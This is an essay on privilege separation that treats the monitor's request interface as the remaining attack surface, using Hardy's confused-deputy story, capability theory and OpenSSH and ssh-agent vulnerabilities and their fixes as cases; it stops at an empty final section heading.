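# The trusted component's request interface as the remaining attack surface in privilege separation

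## How privilege separation works and what it leaves open to attack

Privilege separation divides a program so that most of its code runs without special privileges. A small trusted part, the monitor, keeps the privileges the program needs, such as the right to read the password database. The rest of the code does most of the work, including processing untrusted data, and must send the monitor a request for anything it cannot do itself. An attacker who exploits a bug in that larger part gains control of code with few rights of its own.

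An attacker who controls the larger, unprivileged part can also send the monitor any request they choose, and the monitor will carry out those that pass its checks. These requests make up most of the residual attack surface, which is what the attacker can still attack from that position.

Software that lets a language model take actions is often divided in a similar way. The model is the planner. It selects an action to request and writes a tool call, a structured request that gives a tool's name and arguments. The executor, ordinary software that holds the credentials, carries out the request.

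### From one program to two

A login server shows why an undivided program is dangerous. The server must open terminals, start programs as the logged-in user, and check passwords against a database that ordinary users may not read. Unix-like systems reserve these operations for the superuser, an account with access to everything on the machine. An undivided server therefore runs entirely as the superuser, including the code that unpacks and decompresses network traffic from people who have not yet logged in. One exploitable mistake in that code can give a remote attacker control of the whole machine.

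Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, presented privilege separation as a general answer to this problem. They started from the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, had stated as the rule that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program can follow that rule and still be dangerous, because the job as a whole may need broad privileges. Confining the program from outside does not help much either. An operating system can limit which operations a server performs, but it has no record of whether the remote user gave the right password, so it must permit everything that any logged-in user might need. An attacker who takes over the server gains all of those permissions. Only the server's own code keeps track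 of the login, so Provos and colleagues put the privilege boundary inside the program.

The boundary is the process, a running program whose memory the operating system shields from other processes. The monitor starts first, with full powers, and creates a second process, which the 2003 paper calls the "slave" and which will run unprivileged. This second process confines itself to an empty directory where it cannot create files, then gives up its powers by switching to an otherwise unused user identity. It starts reading from the network only after both steps.

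The two halves need some form of inter-process communication (IPC), such as messages, shared memory or handles passed between them. Here they mainly exchange short messages over a socket, each with a length and a number for the type of request. If its rules allow the request at that moment, the monitor carries it out and returns the result. Provos and colleagues model the monitor as a finite-state machine, here a series of stages, each with its own list of permitted requests. For example, the unprivileged process may request a password check before login but may request a terminal only afterwards. The request interface is the full set of messages that the monitor will accept, with their arguments and permitted order.

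The monitor's reply can include access to an open file as well as information. On Unix, a process refers to an open file by a file descriptor, a small number that stands for access the system has already granted, and one process can pass that access to another. The monitor can therefore open a terminal that the unprivileged process could not open itself, then pass it to that process without giving it the power to open others.

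Ideally, an error in the unprivileged half harms only the attacker, who loses service. Provos and colleagues built privilege separation into OpenSSH, a free and widely used login server, and showed that it would have limited the damage from several serious flaws in earlier versions.

Developers have since divided programs in many other ways, by library, function or thread, and with hardware mechanisms other than the process boundary. Each isolated part is called a compartment. *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a study of 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems, sorts these designs by which parts distrust which others. A sandbox protects the rest of the system from one suspect part. A safebox protects one part, often the holder of a cryptographic key, from everything else. Under mutual distrust, each part is protected from the other. The 2003 design is a sandbox in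 which the suspect part is most of the program.

### The hostile sender

In their security analysis, Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker who exploits an error in the unprivileged process gains complete control of it and can make any system call from there. Privilege separation exists only for this situation, since the developers would have no reason to split the program if they could rely on the unprivileged code they wrote and reviewed.

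The monitor cannot rely on the unprivileged process to behave as written, because an attacker may have replaced its code. In normal operation, that process might always send a user name before a password, state the true length of its data, and pass on the name that the remote client typed. A compromised process need not do any of this, and checks on the unprivileged side give the monitor no protection. The attacker can send any message the monitor will accept, with any arguments that pass its checks, in any order and as often as the rules permit, including combinations that the original program never produces. A reviewer therefore has to find the attack surface by reading what the monitor accepts, because watching what the program ordinarily sends will not reveal it.

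Provos and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the design of the interface matters because it provides a "venue of attack" to an adversary who has compromised the unprivileged process. One danger they describe is a badly formed request, which might trigger a programming error in the monitor. Their defence is a small number of request types, strict checks on each, careful auditing, and a monitor that shuts down at the first invalid request. These are the same kind of errors that privilege separation was meant to contain, but the monitor has much less code in which they can occur.

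Well-formed requests pose a different problem. The paper's example is the private key a server uses to sign proofs of its identity. If the interface let the unprivileged process fetch the key and sign for itself, an attacker who controlled that process could steal the key even if the monitor had no bugs. Provos and colleagues recommend a request for a signature instead, so that the key never leaves the monitor. The attacker could still request signatures for as long as the rules allow, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere later.

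The 2003 analysis also lists some openings outside the request interface: an attacker might exhaust the machine's resources, gather information about it, or make local network connections that other services trust. It also assumes that the operating system's system call interface is secure. Limits on the process and separate confinement tools can reduce several of these risks, but they don't address valid requests that the monitor ought to refuse.

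Lefeuvre and colleagues use the term "interface safety" for validating every flow of control and data across a compartment boundary. They report that tools that divide programs automatically become worse at preventing misuse of the boundary as they rely less on a developer's knowledge of the program, which explains why interface safety is hard to automate. Hardware can enforce rules about which compartment may access which bytes of memory, but whether a user should receive a particular file depends on what the program is for. Dividing a program more finely can make interface safety harder to achieve, because it places boundaries between internal functions that nobody designed to handle hostile callers.

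### Hardy's compiler

The standard example of a valid request with a bad result predates modern privilege separation. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A user running the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

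SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license to write to files in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

Hardy then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output to other directories, but users had good reasons to send it there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to it. It could refuse BILL by name, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until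 someone else granted the license, and anyone trying to catch the problem in advance would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

He attributes the failure to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the rights of the user who started it and the additional rights its license gave it. The license was meant for writing the statistics and the user's rights for writing the debugging output, but the compiler could not specify to the operating system which to apply. The operating system therefore combined a file name from one party with the authority to write from another. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf.

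*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the underlying condition ambient authority, meaning authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program opens a file, it supplies a name but no credentials, and the system decides from the program's identity whether to allow it. The paper compares this to doors without keys, each of which opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy. The compiler needed its right to write in SYSX, but it did harm by using that right for the wrong purpose, and nothing in the request recorded a purpose.

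Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. An attempt to open BILL under the user's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file also grew, and when Hardy last wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

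He came to favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants access to it. CHERIoT (2025), a project that builds a computing platform around capabilities, compares a name to a house's address, which only identifies the house, and a capability to the front-door key, which lets the holder in. If the compiler used capabilities, it would hold one for the statistics file and use it only for statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. Someone with no right to write to BILL would have no such capability, and so could not carry out the attack. The compiler would need no list of forbidden names. Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors close to capabilities already, and a descriptor for an open file can serve as one in an otherwise conventional system.

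The fault also occurs in more recent software. CHERIoT describes a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, from about two years before its article. Attackers could trick Exchange into overwriting important system files because it accepted paths to write to and used its own broad rights to write there. Using handles to particular directories would have prevented this. *ACLs don't*, a Hewlett-Packard Laboratories report, argues that access control lists, which record who may use each resource, cannot give correct decisions once more than two parties are involved, because the information needed for the decision is lost as one party's message leads to another's. At Tymshare, the request that reached the operating system came from the compiler and carried no sign that the file name came from the user. The same loss of information occurs on the web.

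### When the deputy must choose

Capability researchers themselves object to this account. In July 2026 Karp, in the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy*, asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system rules out confused deputies. William Leslie replied that it does not. A deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. The client is then naming a resource again, and it may have no right to the one it picks. Miller and colleagues had conceded much the same in 2003, when they noted that someone who tries every key on a ring in a door is exposed even though all the keys are distinct.

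Leslie answered the objection by saying that the deputy should use a capability the client provides, since the client must then already have the authority. CTSRD-CHERI's *Architectural rules for capability use* gives an example from CHERI, the processor technology beneath CHERIoT. A program that asks the operating system's kernel to work on a region of memory passes a capability for that region, and the kernel can use only that capability, even though it may hold others that give it access to all of memory. A deputy that must use its own authority has to keep each capability tied to the purpose for which it was received. Watson (2024), presenting the CHERI design, calls this the principle of intentional use: software with several privileges must explicitly select which to exercise. A careless programmer can still select the wrong privilege, but ambient authority gives programmers no way to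 select one at all.

How far this reply goes is a question with a formal answer. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, begin with the set of memory locations that an attacker would like to change. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every such location, at least one of two conditions holds at the end of each run:

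- the final value is the same whatever code the attacker supplies; or
- the attacker could have written that value directly, with no authority but its own.

Capabilities stop an attacker from misusing the deputy when the attacker has to tell it which location to write, as in the compiler story, but not when the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker influences only what it writes. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's text into a protected database, or a program may write 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a setting that the attacker controls. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are enough if the privileged code neither starts with a capability for any protected location of interest nor can find one in memory, but they add that this restriction makes a language useless for almost all practical purposes.

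Requiring a capability with every request would defeat the purpose of a monitor. The unprivileged process sends requests because it lacks the authority to act itself, so for the most important ones it has no capability to provide. A login server's monitor, for example, has to use its own rights to look up a user whom the unprivileged process names in the password database. Some influence across the boundary is also legitimate. Rajani and colleagues note that a compiler's customer properly affects the billing file by, for instance, submitting a longer program. Their definition exempts code that the programmer has marked as deliberately acting on another party's input. Someone still has to decide how much influence to permit and write the code that enforces the limit. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, took a similar view of ordinary programs in the 2026 thread. He wrote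 that a deputy is safe if it accepts only capabilities as designations, but that many normal deputies cannot meet such a severe restriction, and most of those are still not vulnerable.

In privilege separation, capabilities are a strong remedy when the requester can supply its own authority for the resource it names. When it can't, protection depends on the monitor's checks.

### Three kinds of fault

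Setting aside badly formed requests, the important faults at a request interface fall into three kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by how they are fixed.

Sometimes a request grants more than the job requires, even though the monitor handles it as specified and the sender is entitled to use it. An interface that exports a signing key is a clear example. The fix is to narrow or remove the request.

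In a confused deputy problem, the operation is legitimate for some party. Tymshare's compiler had to write in SYSX, and the company's own staff may have been allowed to edit BILL. The problem arises when the deputy uses its authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. The fix is to allow the operation only if that party has the right to perform it, using either a capability or an explicit check.

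Forgeable state is a flaw in which the monitor bases a decision on information that the unprivileged side supplies or can change, such as a user name or a record that login succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a system that checks every access for authority needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that its designers should be wary of remembered results from earlier checks. The monitor can prevent forgery by establishing such facts itself and keeping them where the unprivileged side cannot write. Provos and colleagues do this for logins in which the server issues a challenge and the user must return the matching response. The monitor creates the challenge, stores it, and compares the response with its own copy. If the monitor let the unprivileged process specify which challenge was outstanding, an attacker could submit an old one with a known answer.

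These kinds of fault overlap in practice. If the monitor accepts a forged user name, it acts for the wrong person, so forgeable state has made it a confused deputy. Hardy's case involved no forgery, since the user gave a real file name and the compiler did have its license. A request to write to any path the sender chooses may be too broad for its job, and it also makes any monitor with wide disk access a confused deputy. Narrowing such a request limits the damage from the other faults but does not fix them. For example, a monitor that signs data and never releases the key will still sign for the wrong person if it takes that person's name from the attacker.

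## OpenSSH: a short list of permitted requests, and login state that could be overwritten

OpenSSH has used privilege separation by default since 2002 and made it mandatory in version 7.5, according to Linux Magazine's *OpenSSH 7.5 Released*. Few request interfaces have such a long public record. The source code is public, each release has notes from the developers, and outside engineers have disputed parts of the design in detail.

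### A login, request by request

When a client connects, the server creates a monitor for that connection, and the monitor creates an unprivileged process to handle the network traffic. The monitor then waits for requests and looks up each one in a table. Each entry gives the request type, flags that restrict its use, and the function that carries it out.

The client and server begin by agreeing on encryption keys. In the design that Provos and colleagues describe, the monitor accepts only two requests from the unprivileged process at this stage, and each only once. The first is to pick a suitable set of large numbers, which one common method of key agreement needs, from a file that the process cannot open. The second is to sign a hash, a short digest of everything the two sides have exchanged so far. The signature proves to the client that it has reached the right server.

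After the key exchange, the only valid request is to look up a user. The unprivileged process sends the monitor the name that the client sent. The monitor looks up the name in the password database, stores it, and reports whether that user may log in. If the name is invalid, communication with the client continues, but every attempt to authenticate fails.

The monitor then accepts authentication requests. Password login takes one request, and the monitor returns success or failure. Public-key login takes two. In the first, the monitor checks whether the user may log in with that key, and in the second it verifies a signature that the client made with it. The monitor keeps its own copy of the approved key between the two requests, so the process cannot get approval for one key and then present a signature from another. Once the monitor has accepted a login, it switches to a second table. The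 process can then request new encryption keys during a long session, or have the monitor open or close a terminal.

The monitor's source code in the FreeBSD operating system's copy of OpenSSH, as revised in December 2024, shows how the table enforces these stages. One flag disables a request after its first use. Another marks requests that take part in authentication, and a third marks those that may decide its outcome. For example, a request to check whether a key is acceptable is part of authentication but cannot complete a login, while a request to verify a signature can. If the function handling a request without this last flag reports a successful login, the monitor terminates. It also terminates if it receives a request that is missing from the table or not allowed at that moment, so an attacker who sends such a request loses the connection.

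Each function enables the requests that may follow it, so no single piece of code describes the order of the stages. The signing function, for example, enables the user lookup. This keeps the code short, but the order is only as strict as the functions that enable the requests, which caused a problem with PAM in 2015.

Provos and colleagues sort requests into three types by what the unprivileged process expects to receive. Most requests in OpenSSH are for information, such as whether a password is correct. A capability request returns an open file descriptor, for example when the monitor opens a terminal. A change-of-identity request turns the unprivileged process into one that runs as the logged-in user, and it is the hardest of the three to implement.

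The capability request works only if the operating system can pass descriptors between processes. According to the 2003 paper, separation otherwise has to end at login. In the notes for version 10.6, OpenSSH (2026) reported that on a few old platforms that cannot do this, including QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5, the process serving a logged-in user still ran as the superuser. The user could get it to do some things that the system would normally have refused, such as listening on reserved network ports. The developers disabled two forwarding features on those platforms and plan to drop support for them unless someone finds an alternative.

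### The signing request

The signing request keeps the server's private key in the monitor. *Sun's Alternative "Privilege Separation" for OpenSSH* (2008) points out that someone who has this key can pose not only as the server but also as that machine when logging in to others. The paper, from Sun Microsystems, which shipped its own modified OpenSSH, describes the second attack as easier in practice.

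Sun's engineers agreed with separating privileges but objected to how OpenSSH handled signatures. They thought the monitor had become an "oracle", a component that would sign anything the unprivileged processes gave it. The monitor receives only a hash, and nobody can tell from a hash what data went into it. They thought the risk came from separating signing from computing what to sign.

The objection still held in part for the code that FreeBSD carried in 2024. That version also lets a server prove to a connected client that it holds additional keys. The monitor builds its own copy of the message expected for these proofs and refuses to sign anything different. It does no such check for key exchange. In a code comment, a developer wonders about adding one but says "it's not trivial", because the monitor signs a hash and never receives the full set of values.

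When the monitor cannot check the content of a request, it can still limit how often it answers. It gives only one signature before login. After login, the 2024 table sets no limit, because a client may renew its encryption keys more than once. The developers tightened the rule for the extra proofs in August 2026, and since OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) each host key can produce at most one signature when a client asks for those proofs.

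Sun's monitor instead processed every key renewal message and signed only material it had generated, which removed the oracle. In return, Sun did not separate the initial key exchange or user authentication, so the code that handles data from people who have not yet logged in kept its privileges. Sun counted about 20 requests in OpenSSH's monitor protocol and 5 in its own, but the gain in simplicity was smaller than this difference because Sun's monitor also had to process about 14 standard key renewal messages.

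### What the line counts can support

Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines, or 2%, and added about 3,000 lines for the monitor and for packing data to send between processes. They then counted the lines that run on each side of the privilege boundary, including code from outside libraries.

| Source of the code | Lines without privilege | Lines with privilege |
|---|---:|---:|
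| OpenSSH itself | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL (cryptography) | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib (compression) | 4,091 | 0 |
| S/Key (one-time passwords) | 0 | 879 |
| Total | 17,589 (67.7%) | 8,391 (32.3%) |

From these totals they infer that about two thirds of the programming errors found or introduced later will not let an attacker gain privileges, and that only one third of the code needs intensive auditing. They call this a "back of the envelope" analysis, and it assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code.

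For ordinary bugs in code that handles network data, the estimate may be too cautious. Provos and colleagues examine five serious flaws: an integer overflow in a function that processes packets, an off-by-one error in the code for channels, a memory error in zlib, a bug in passing Kerberos tickets, and an error in challenge-response authentication. All five were in code that the new design runs without privilege. If bugs were spread at random across the lines of code, this would happen about one time in seven, so the result could be luck, and Provos and colleagues also chose which flaws to examine. But there is good reason to expect it, because the design moves the code that parses strangers' data to the unprivileged side, and a remote attacker can reach bugs in that code most easily. Three of the five flaws could be exploited before login, in code that Sun's alternative would have left privileged.

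The estimate is weaker for the privileged third of the code, where some lines matter far more than others. Nearly half of that third comes from OpenSSL, mostly for hashing and arithmetic on large numbers. The monitor itself has only 900 lines, but they interpret messages from a process that an attacker may control.

The monitor also relies on code that existed before the split. Sun's engineers noted that it still parsed users' key files and called external authentication modules, so bugs there were as exploitable as in an undivided server. OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) describe a recent example, a way to bypass password authentication on some Linux systems that use the musl C library when OpenSSH runs without PAM, a framework for checking identities. The developers say the root cause is outside the server, but they added a workaround to OpenSSH in November 2026. The monitor decides whether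 to accept a password, so privilege separation does not protect against an error in that decision.

Line counts also leave out faults that arise only because the program is divided. For example, when two processes share the work of a login, one may send the other the user name twice, and each may hold its own copy, so the developers have to decide which copy is authoritative.

### Two names in one login record

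PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules) lets an administrator choose how a Unix system checks identities, for example with a password, a one-time code or a central directory. Its modules may need to send the user several prompts, which the login server relays. OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2002) warned administrators that this kind of login did not yet work with privilege separation. In 2003 the developers of OpenSSH's portable version, which runs on systems other than OpenBSD, merged PAM code from FreeBSD. Jodeit (2015), in the mailing-list thread *CVE request*, traced two faults in the monitor to that merge.

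Blue Frost Security, the German security company where Jodeit worked, published the details in *BFS-SA-2015-002* (2015). The more serious fault is CVE-2015-6563. When the monitor looked up the user logging in, it stored the user name and the account's entry from the password database. But when a PAM conversation began, the unprivileged process sent the name again, and the monitor overwrote the old one without changing the account entry.

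In normal operation the two names were identical, so sending the name twice did no harm. But a compromised process could send a different name the second time. PAM then checked the credentials of the user in the stored name, while the server logged in the user in the account entry. An attacker with one ordinary account could therefore log in as another user, including the superuser.

The once-only flag did not prevent this, because it only stopped the process from requesting a second user lookup. The PAM request could still change the stored name. The fault is a case of forgeable state leading to a confused deputy, since the monitor used its power to log people in on behalf of someone who had proved a different identity.

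Blue Frost Security also makes a small historical error, dating the introduction of privilege separation to OpenSSH 5.9. The developers' notes from June 2002 already describe it, and Provos and colleagues published their paper in 2003.

The developers fixed the fault in version 7.0, in August 2015, by no longer sending the username a second time. PAM "already has it", according to openSUSE's backport of the fix, *openssh-6.6p1-pam_privsep_dont_resend_username.patch*. The monitor needed no new check because the request no longer carried the argument that an attacker could forge.

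In *OpenSSH, PAM and user names* (2015), the FreeBSD developer Dag-Erling Smørgrav disagreed that the old behaviour was a bug, arguing that PAM deliberately allows a user name to change during authentication. A site might map many people to a single shared account, or translate Windows user names that Unix programs cannot handle. He still accepted the patch because he thought it right to treat the unprivileged process as possibly hostile and expected almost no users to notice the change. He also suggested that OpenSSH could compare the name from PAM with the original and issue a warning or drop the connection if they differed.

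Comparing account names also causes problems. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *Bug 2423900*, a user of OpenSSH 10.2 reported that when the account name was typed in capitals, PAM accepted the password but the server still refused the login. In January 2026 Alexander Bokovoy suggested changing a check that an OpenSSH contributor had recently added. He wrote that the server should look up the name PAM returned and compare the two accounts' numeric IDs, which determine a user's powers on Unix, instead of the spelling of the names. PAM could then rewrite the name in a standard form, as long as it still led to the same account.

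Login state can also be mishandled when no process is compromised. Version 10.6 fixed a bug in the server's use of GSSAPI, an interface that many organisations use for single sign-on. Credentials from a failed GSSAPI attempt could remain available after the user logged in by another method. The server now stores them only after an attempt succeeds, and resets the GSSAPI state before a new attempt.

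### Requests in the wrong order

The other fault from the 2003 merge, CVE-2015-6564, concerned the order of requests. During a PAM login, the monitor keeps an in-memory record of the conversation with the modules, and a request at the end makes it release that memory. The monitor allowed this request only once, because releasing the same memory twice is a well-known error. But the unprivileged process could still release the record and then send other PAM requests that used it. This is a use-after-free, in which a program reads memory that it has released and that may by then hold something else.

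The record included the connections between the monitor and the PAM modules. Blue Frost Security therefore considered whether an attacker who controlled the new contents of that memory could answer in PAM's place and approve any login. This probably would not have worked, because the only PAM request with the flag that let it decide a login was the one that released the record. An attacker would have had to send that request once to cause the fault and again to complete the login, and the monitor accepted it only once. The company found no useful way to exploit the fault, though it left open that a "creative mind" might.

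Neither rule was a defence against this particular error. Their combined effect was fortunate, and it covered only one possible use of the fault.

The table also allowed PAM requests that were unnecessary under the server's configuration. On the mailing list, a developer known as Solar Designer asked whether administrators could protect themselves by disabling the login methods that used this code. Jodeit replied that this would not rule out the use-after-free, because a compromised process could still send all the PAM requests as long as PAM support was on. The setting controlled which login methods the server offered to clients, but the monitor did not use it to restrict the requests it accepted.

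In the notes for version 7.4, OpenSSH (2016) announced that it would enforce the order of authentication requests more strictly, and that the monitor would allow them only when the configuration enabled the corresponding method. These rules appear in FreeBSD's copy of the later code. After PAM starts, the monitor permits a request to begin a conversation, but only if the administrator has allowed that kind of login. Once the conversation has begun, the monitor permits a request for the modules' questions, and after that request it permits an answer. When the monitor releases the record, it also clears its reference to it, so if a request arrives late, the monitor has no record to use and terminates.

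Nobody knew of a way to exploit either fault without first taking over the unprivileged process through some other bug. When a FreeBSD user asked whether one customer on a shared server could use them against another, Smørgrav (2015) replied in the thread *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-15:22.openssh* that the project had issued its advisory because "by definition, the unprivileged child is assumed to be hostile". Under that assumption, a flaw in the monitor is worth fixing even if attackers cannot currently reach it, because the next bug in the unprivileged code could let them.

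Severity scores are less suited to a flaw that depends on another flaw. CVE-2015-6563 scored 1.9 out of 10 on an older version of the common scale, and Smørgrav complained in 2015 that even this rating made exploitation look too easy. In May 2026, OpenCVE's database entry *CVE-2015-6563* (2015) gained a score of 6.4 on a newer version of the scale. The 2026 assessment records that an attack is difficult and that the attacker must already have high privileges, but also that a successful attack would have a high impact on secrecy, integrity and availability. It lists no known exploitation. The flaw had not become more dangerous in the meantime, and most systems had long since received the fix.

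A low severity score was reasonable for deciding which server to patch first, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor worked. Once attackers controlled the unprivileged process, they needed only one valid account to exploit CVE-2015-6563.

### Moving a connection between processes

At login, a process running as the user must replace the unprivileged one, because Unix offers no portable way for a process without superuser privileges to change its identity. In the 2003 design, the old process exits and the monitor starts a new one, which switches to the user's identity. To keep the client's connection open, the new process needs the encryption keys, the counters for packets sent and received, any buffered data, and the compression state.

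Provos and colleagues wrote that "exporting state is messy." In their design, the old process packed most of this data into a message and sent it to the monitor, which passed it on for the new process to unpack. Because the monitor did not unpack the data, corrupted contents could not harm it.

Compression did not fit this scheme. The zlib library treats a connection's traffic as one continuous stream and builds a dictionary as it goes, so the server cannot restart with an empty one. The dictionary also contains many references to specific memory addresses. The monitor and the unprivileged process therefore shared a region of memory where zlib stored its data, and the monitor rebuilt the region's tracking records after the old process ended. This shared memory linked the two processes without going through the request table, so none of the table's flags or stages applied to it.

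The paper describes an alternative with three processes. The first unprivileged process would keep encrypting and decrypting traffic after login, while a second ran the user's commands. This design would need no exported state or shared memory. The paper rejects it because every login would take another process, data would need extra copying, and three processes are harder to coordinate than two. The paper also argues that the design would add little security. A bug in the encryption code might let an attacker run commands as the logged-in user, but someone who has logged in can usually do that anyway. This argument considers only what an attacker could do as the user, not whether shared memory might give an attacker a way to reach the monitor.

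Thirteen years later it did, with CVE-2016-10012, a fault in the code that managed the shared memory. The code tested whether a request for memory stayed within bounds, but some compilers removed the test. A compiler may assume that certain kinds of arithmetic overflow never happen, so it can delete a test that could fail only after such an overflow. Guido Vranken found the fault using a research tool that looks for code of this sort. According to OpenSSH, the fault might have allowed an attacker who had compromised the unprivileged process to attack the monitor.

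The server had also left the shared memory accessible when compression before login was switched off, which had been the default for more than ten years. Servers that had never used the feature still had its attack surface, much as servers had accepted PAM requests for login methods they did not offer.

The developers removed compression before login from the server in version 7.4. They wrote that it had probably seemed reasonable in the 1990s, but by 2016 was clearly a bad idea, both for cryptographic reasons and because it increased the attack surface. Correcting the bounds test would have fixed the reported error, but removing the feature meant the monitor no longer had to share memory for it.

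The same release closed another possible leak through memory. A forked Unix process starts with a copy of its parent's memory. Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported that fragments of the server's private key could in theory remain in memory after the server read the key from a file, and so reach the unprivileged process without any request. Nobody had observed this with keys of normal size, but such a leak would have undermined the purpose of the signing request, which is to keep the key out of the unprivileged process.

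Separate programs avoid the problem, because a process that loads a new program discards the memory it inherited. Damien Miller described the OpenSSH developers' plan to do this in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?* (July 2024). Version 9.8 had already moved the handling of each connection out of the main server into a program called sshd-session, but the monitor and the unprivileged processes were still copies of that program. Miller expected to give each unprivileged stage its own program and, in the portable version, to add a helper for PAM. The processes would then inherit no memory from one another and share very little code.

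In April 2025, OpenSSH 10.0 moved user authentication into a program named sshd-auth (OpenSSH, 2025). The code that strangers can reach before login has an address space entirely separate from the code that serves the rest of the connection, and it leaves memory once authentication ends.

The new program still depends on the monitor's requests, and the split added more of them. Because the new process inherits nothing, it has to receive its configuration some other way. The monitor's table in FreeBSD's copy now begins with a request, absent in 2003, that returns the server's settings and public keys and works only once before login. A later reply sends more settings, and a developer's comment warns that it "leaks raw pointers", meaning the addresses of data in the monitor's memory. Such addresses can help an attacker exploit a memory error. Some of the data that used to pass unseen through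 inherited memory now passes in messages that a reviewer can read and the developers can restrict.

Version 10.4 (July 2026) added stricter encoding and validation of the connection state that the server's processes pass to one another. Miller wrote in *Announce* (2026) that this "somewhat further hardens" the server against attacks on sshd-auth and sshd-session. The developers also rewrote much of the server's configuration-handling code so that a process on the other side of the privilege boundary receives a more exact copy of the configuration. The announcement lists both changes under bug fixes, and no known attack prompted them.

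## ssh-agent: a key holder that must work out who is asking

The monitor in OpenSSH's server takes requests only from processes it created. ssh-agent, a smaller OpenSSH program, answers any program that can connect to it. It runs on the user's own machine and holds the private keys that the user logs in with.

### Signatures for anyone who can connect

To log in with a key pair, a user puts the public key on the server and keeps the private key. At each login, the client signs a message containing the user name and an identifier for the connection, and the server checks the signature against the public key. Most people protect the private key with a passphrase. To avoid typing it at every login, they can load the key into ssh-agent once, and the agent keeps the decrypted key in memory.

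Damien Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* (2026), the standard for communicating with programs like ssh-agent, defines a short list of requests. A client can add or remove keys, list their public halves, request a signature, and lock or unlock the agent with a passphrase. No request returns a private key. The protocol does not authenticate clients, so anyone who can reach the agent's socket can usually obtain signatures. File permissions on the socket have to keep other users out.

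Agent forwarding extends this arrangement to other machines. A user logged in to one server may want to connect from there to a second, or fetch code from a private repository, but copying the private key to the first server would expose it. With forwarding, the first server opens a socket and passes whatever programs send to it back over the SSH connection to the agent on the user's machine. The signature returns by the same route.

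File permissions also protect the new socket, but the server's superuser can bypass them. *The Problem with SSH Agent Forwarding* (2019) quotes the OpenSSH manual's warning that an attacker with that power can't extract the keys but can use them to log in elsewhere. The attacker can't use the keys after the connection closes, but a single login before then may be enough to set up another way in.

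This happened in 2019 to Matrix.org, which runs a server for an open messaging network. According to Matrix.org's *We have discovered and addressed a security breach* (2019), an attacker took over a server for automated builds on 13 March. On 4 April the attacker hijacked an agent that a user had forwarded when logging in to one of the build machines, and used it to reach production systems. No key had to leave the agent, because the agent acted as a confused deputy, signing with the user's authority for whoever controlled the build machine.

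### Modules named by a remote client

Some private keys are stored on a smart card or another hardware token, and the agent needs a driver to use them. Many of these drivers are modules that follow the PKCS#11 standard. A module is a shared library that a program loads while running. A client asking the agent to add a token's keys could name the module's file. Loading a library usually runs some of its code immediately. OpenSSH's agent loads modules in a separate helper process, so a module does not share memory with the agent's keys, but its code still runs on the user's machine.

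The request made sense for a user plugging in a card, but forwarded clients could send it too. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported that an attacker who controlled the forwarded socket, and could also write a file to the machine running the agent, could make the agent load a hostile module (CVE-2016-10009). The attacker could therefore run code on a user's machine from a remote server the user had logged in to. As with Hardy's compiler, one party supplied the file name and another supplied the authority to use the file.

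OpenSSH 7.4, released in December 2016, restricted the agent to loading modules from a list of trusted locations. The default list covers the system's library directories, which ordinary users cannot write to. But those directories also hold many libraries that are not token drivers.

In 2023 the security company Qualys found that an attacker could abuse some of these libraries through a forwarded connection. The attacker no longer had to place a file on the user's machine to exploit this flaw, CVE-2023-38408. According to OpenSSH (2023), a remote attack required only that specific libraries were present there and that the user had forwarded the agent to a system the attacker controlled. Abbasi (2023), in *CVE-2023-38408*, reports that Qualys built a working demonstration on two versions of Ubuntu Desktop and thought other Linux distributions were probably exploitable. According to the vulnerability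 record, reproduced in Launchpad's *CVE 2023-38408*, the flaw exists because the 2016 flaw was not completely fixed.

The developers removed the main precondition for the attack and changed the agent to refuse requests from remote clients to load PKCS#11 modules unless the user explicitly allows them. The new rule restricted who could make such a request, whereas the 2016 fix had restricted which file the request could name. The rule caused little disruption, because few people need a remote server to load a module on their laptop.

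To enforce that rule, the agent must distinguish remote clients from local ones. The release notes warn that it depends on the SSH client for this information, and that forwarding the socket with other tools may bypass the restriction. In the 2026 standard, Miller also advises that agents prevent a module from accessing their other keys, for example by loading it in a separate process, as OpenSSH's agent already does.

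### Telling the agent where a request came from

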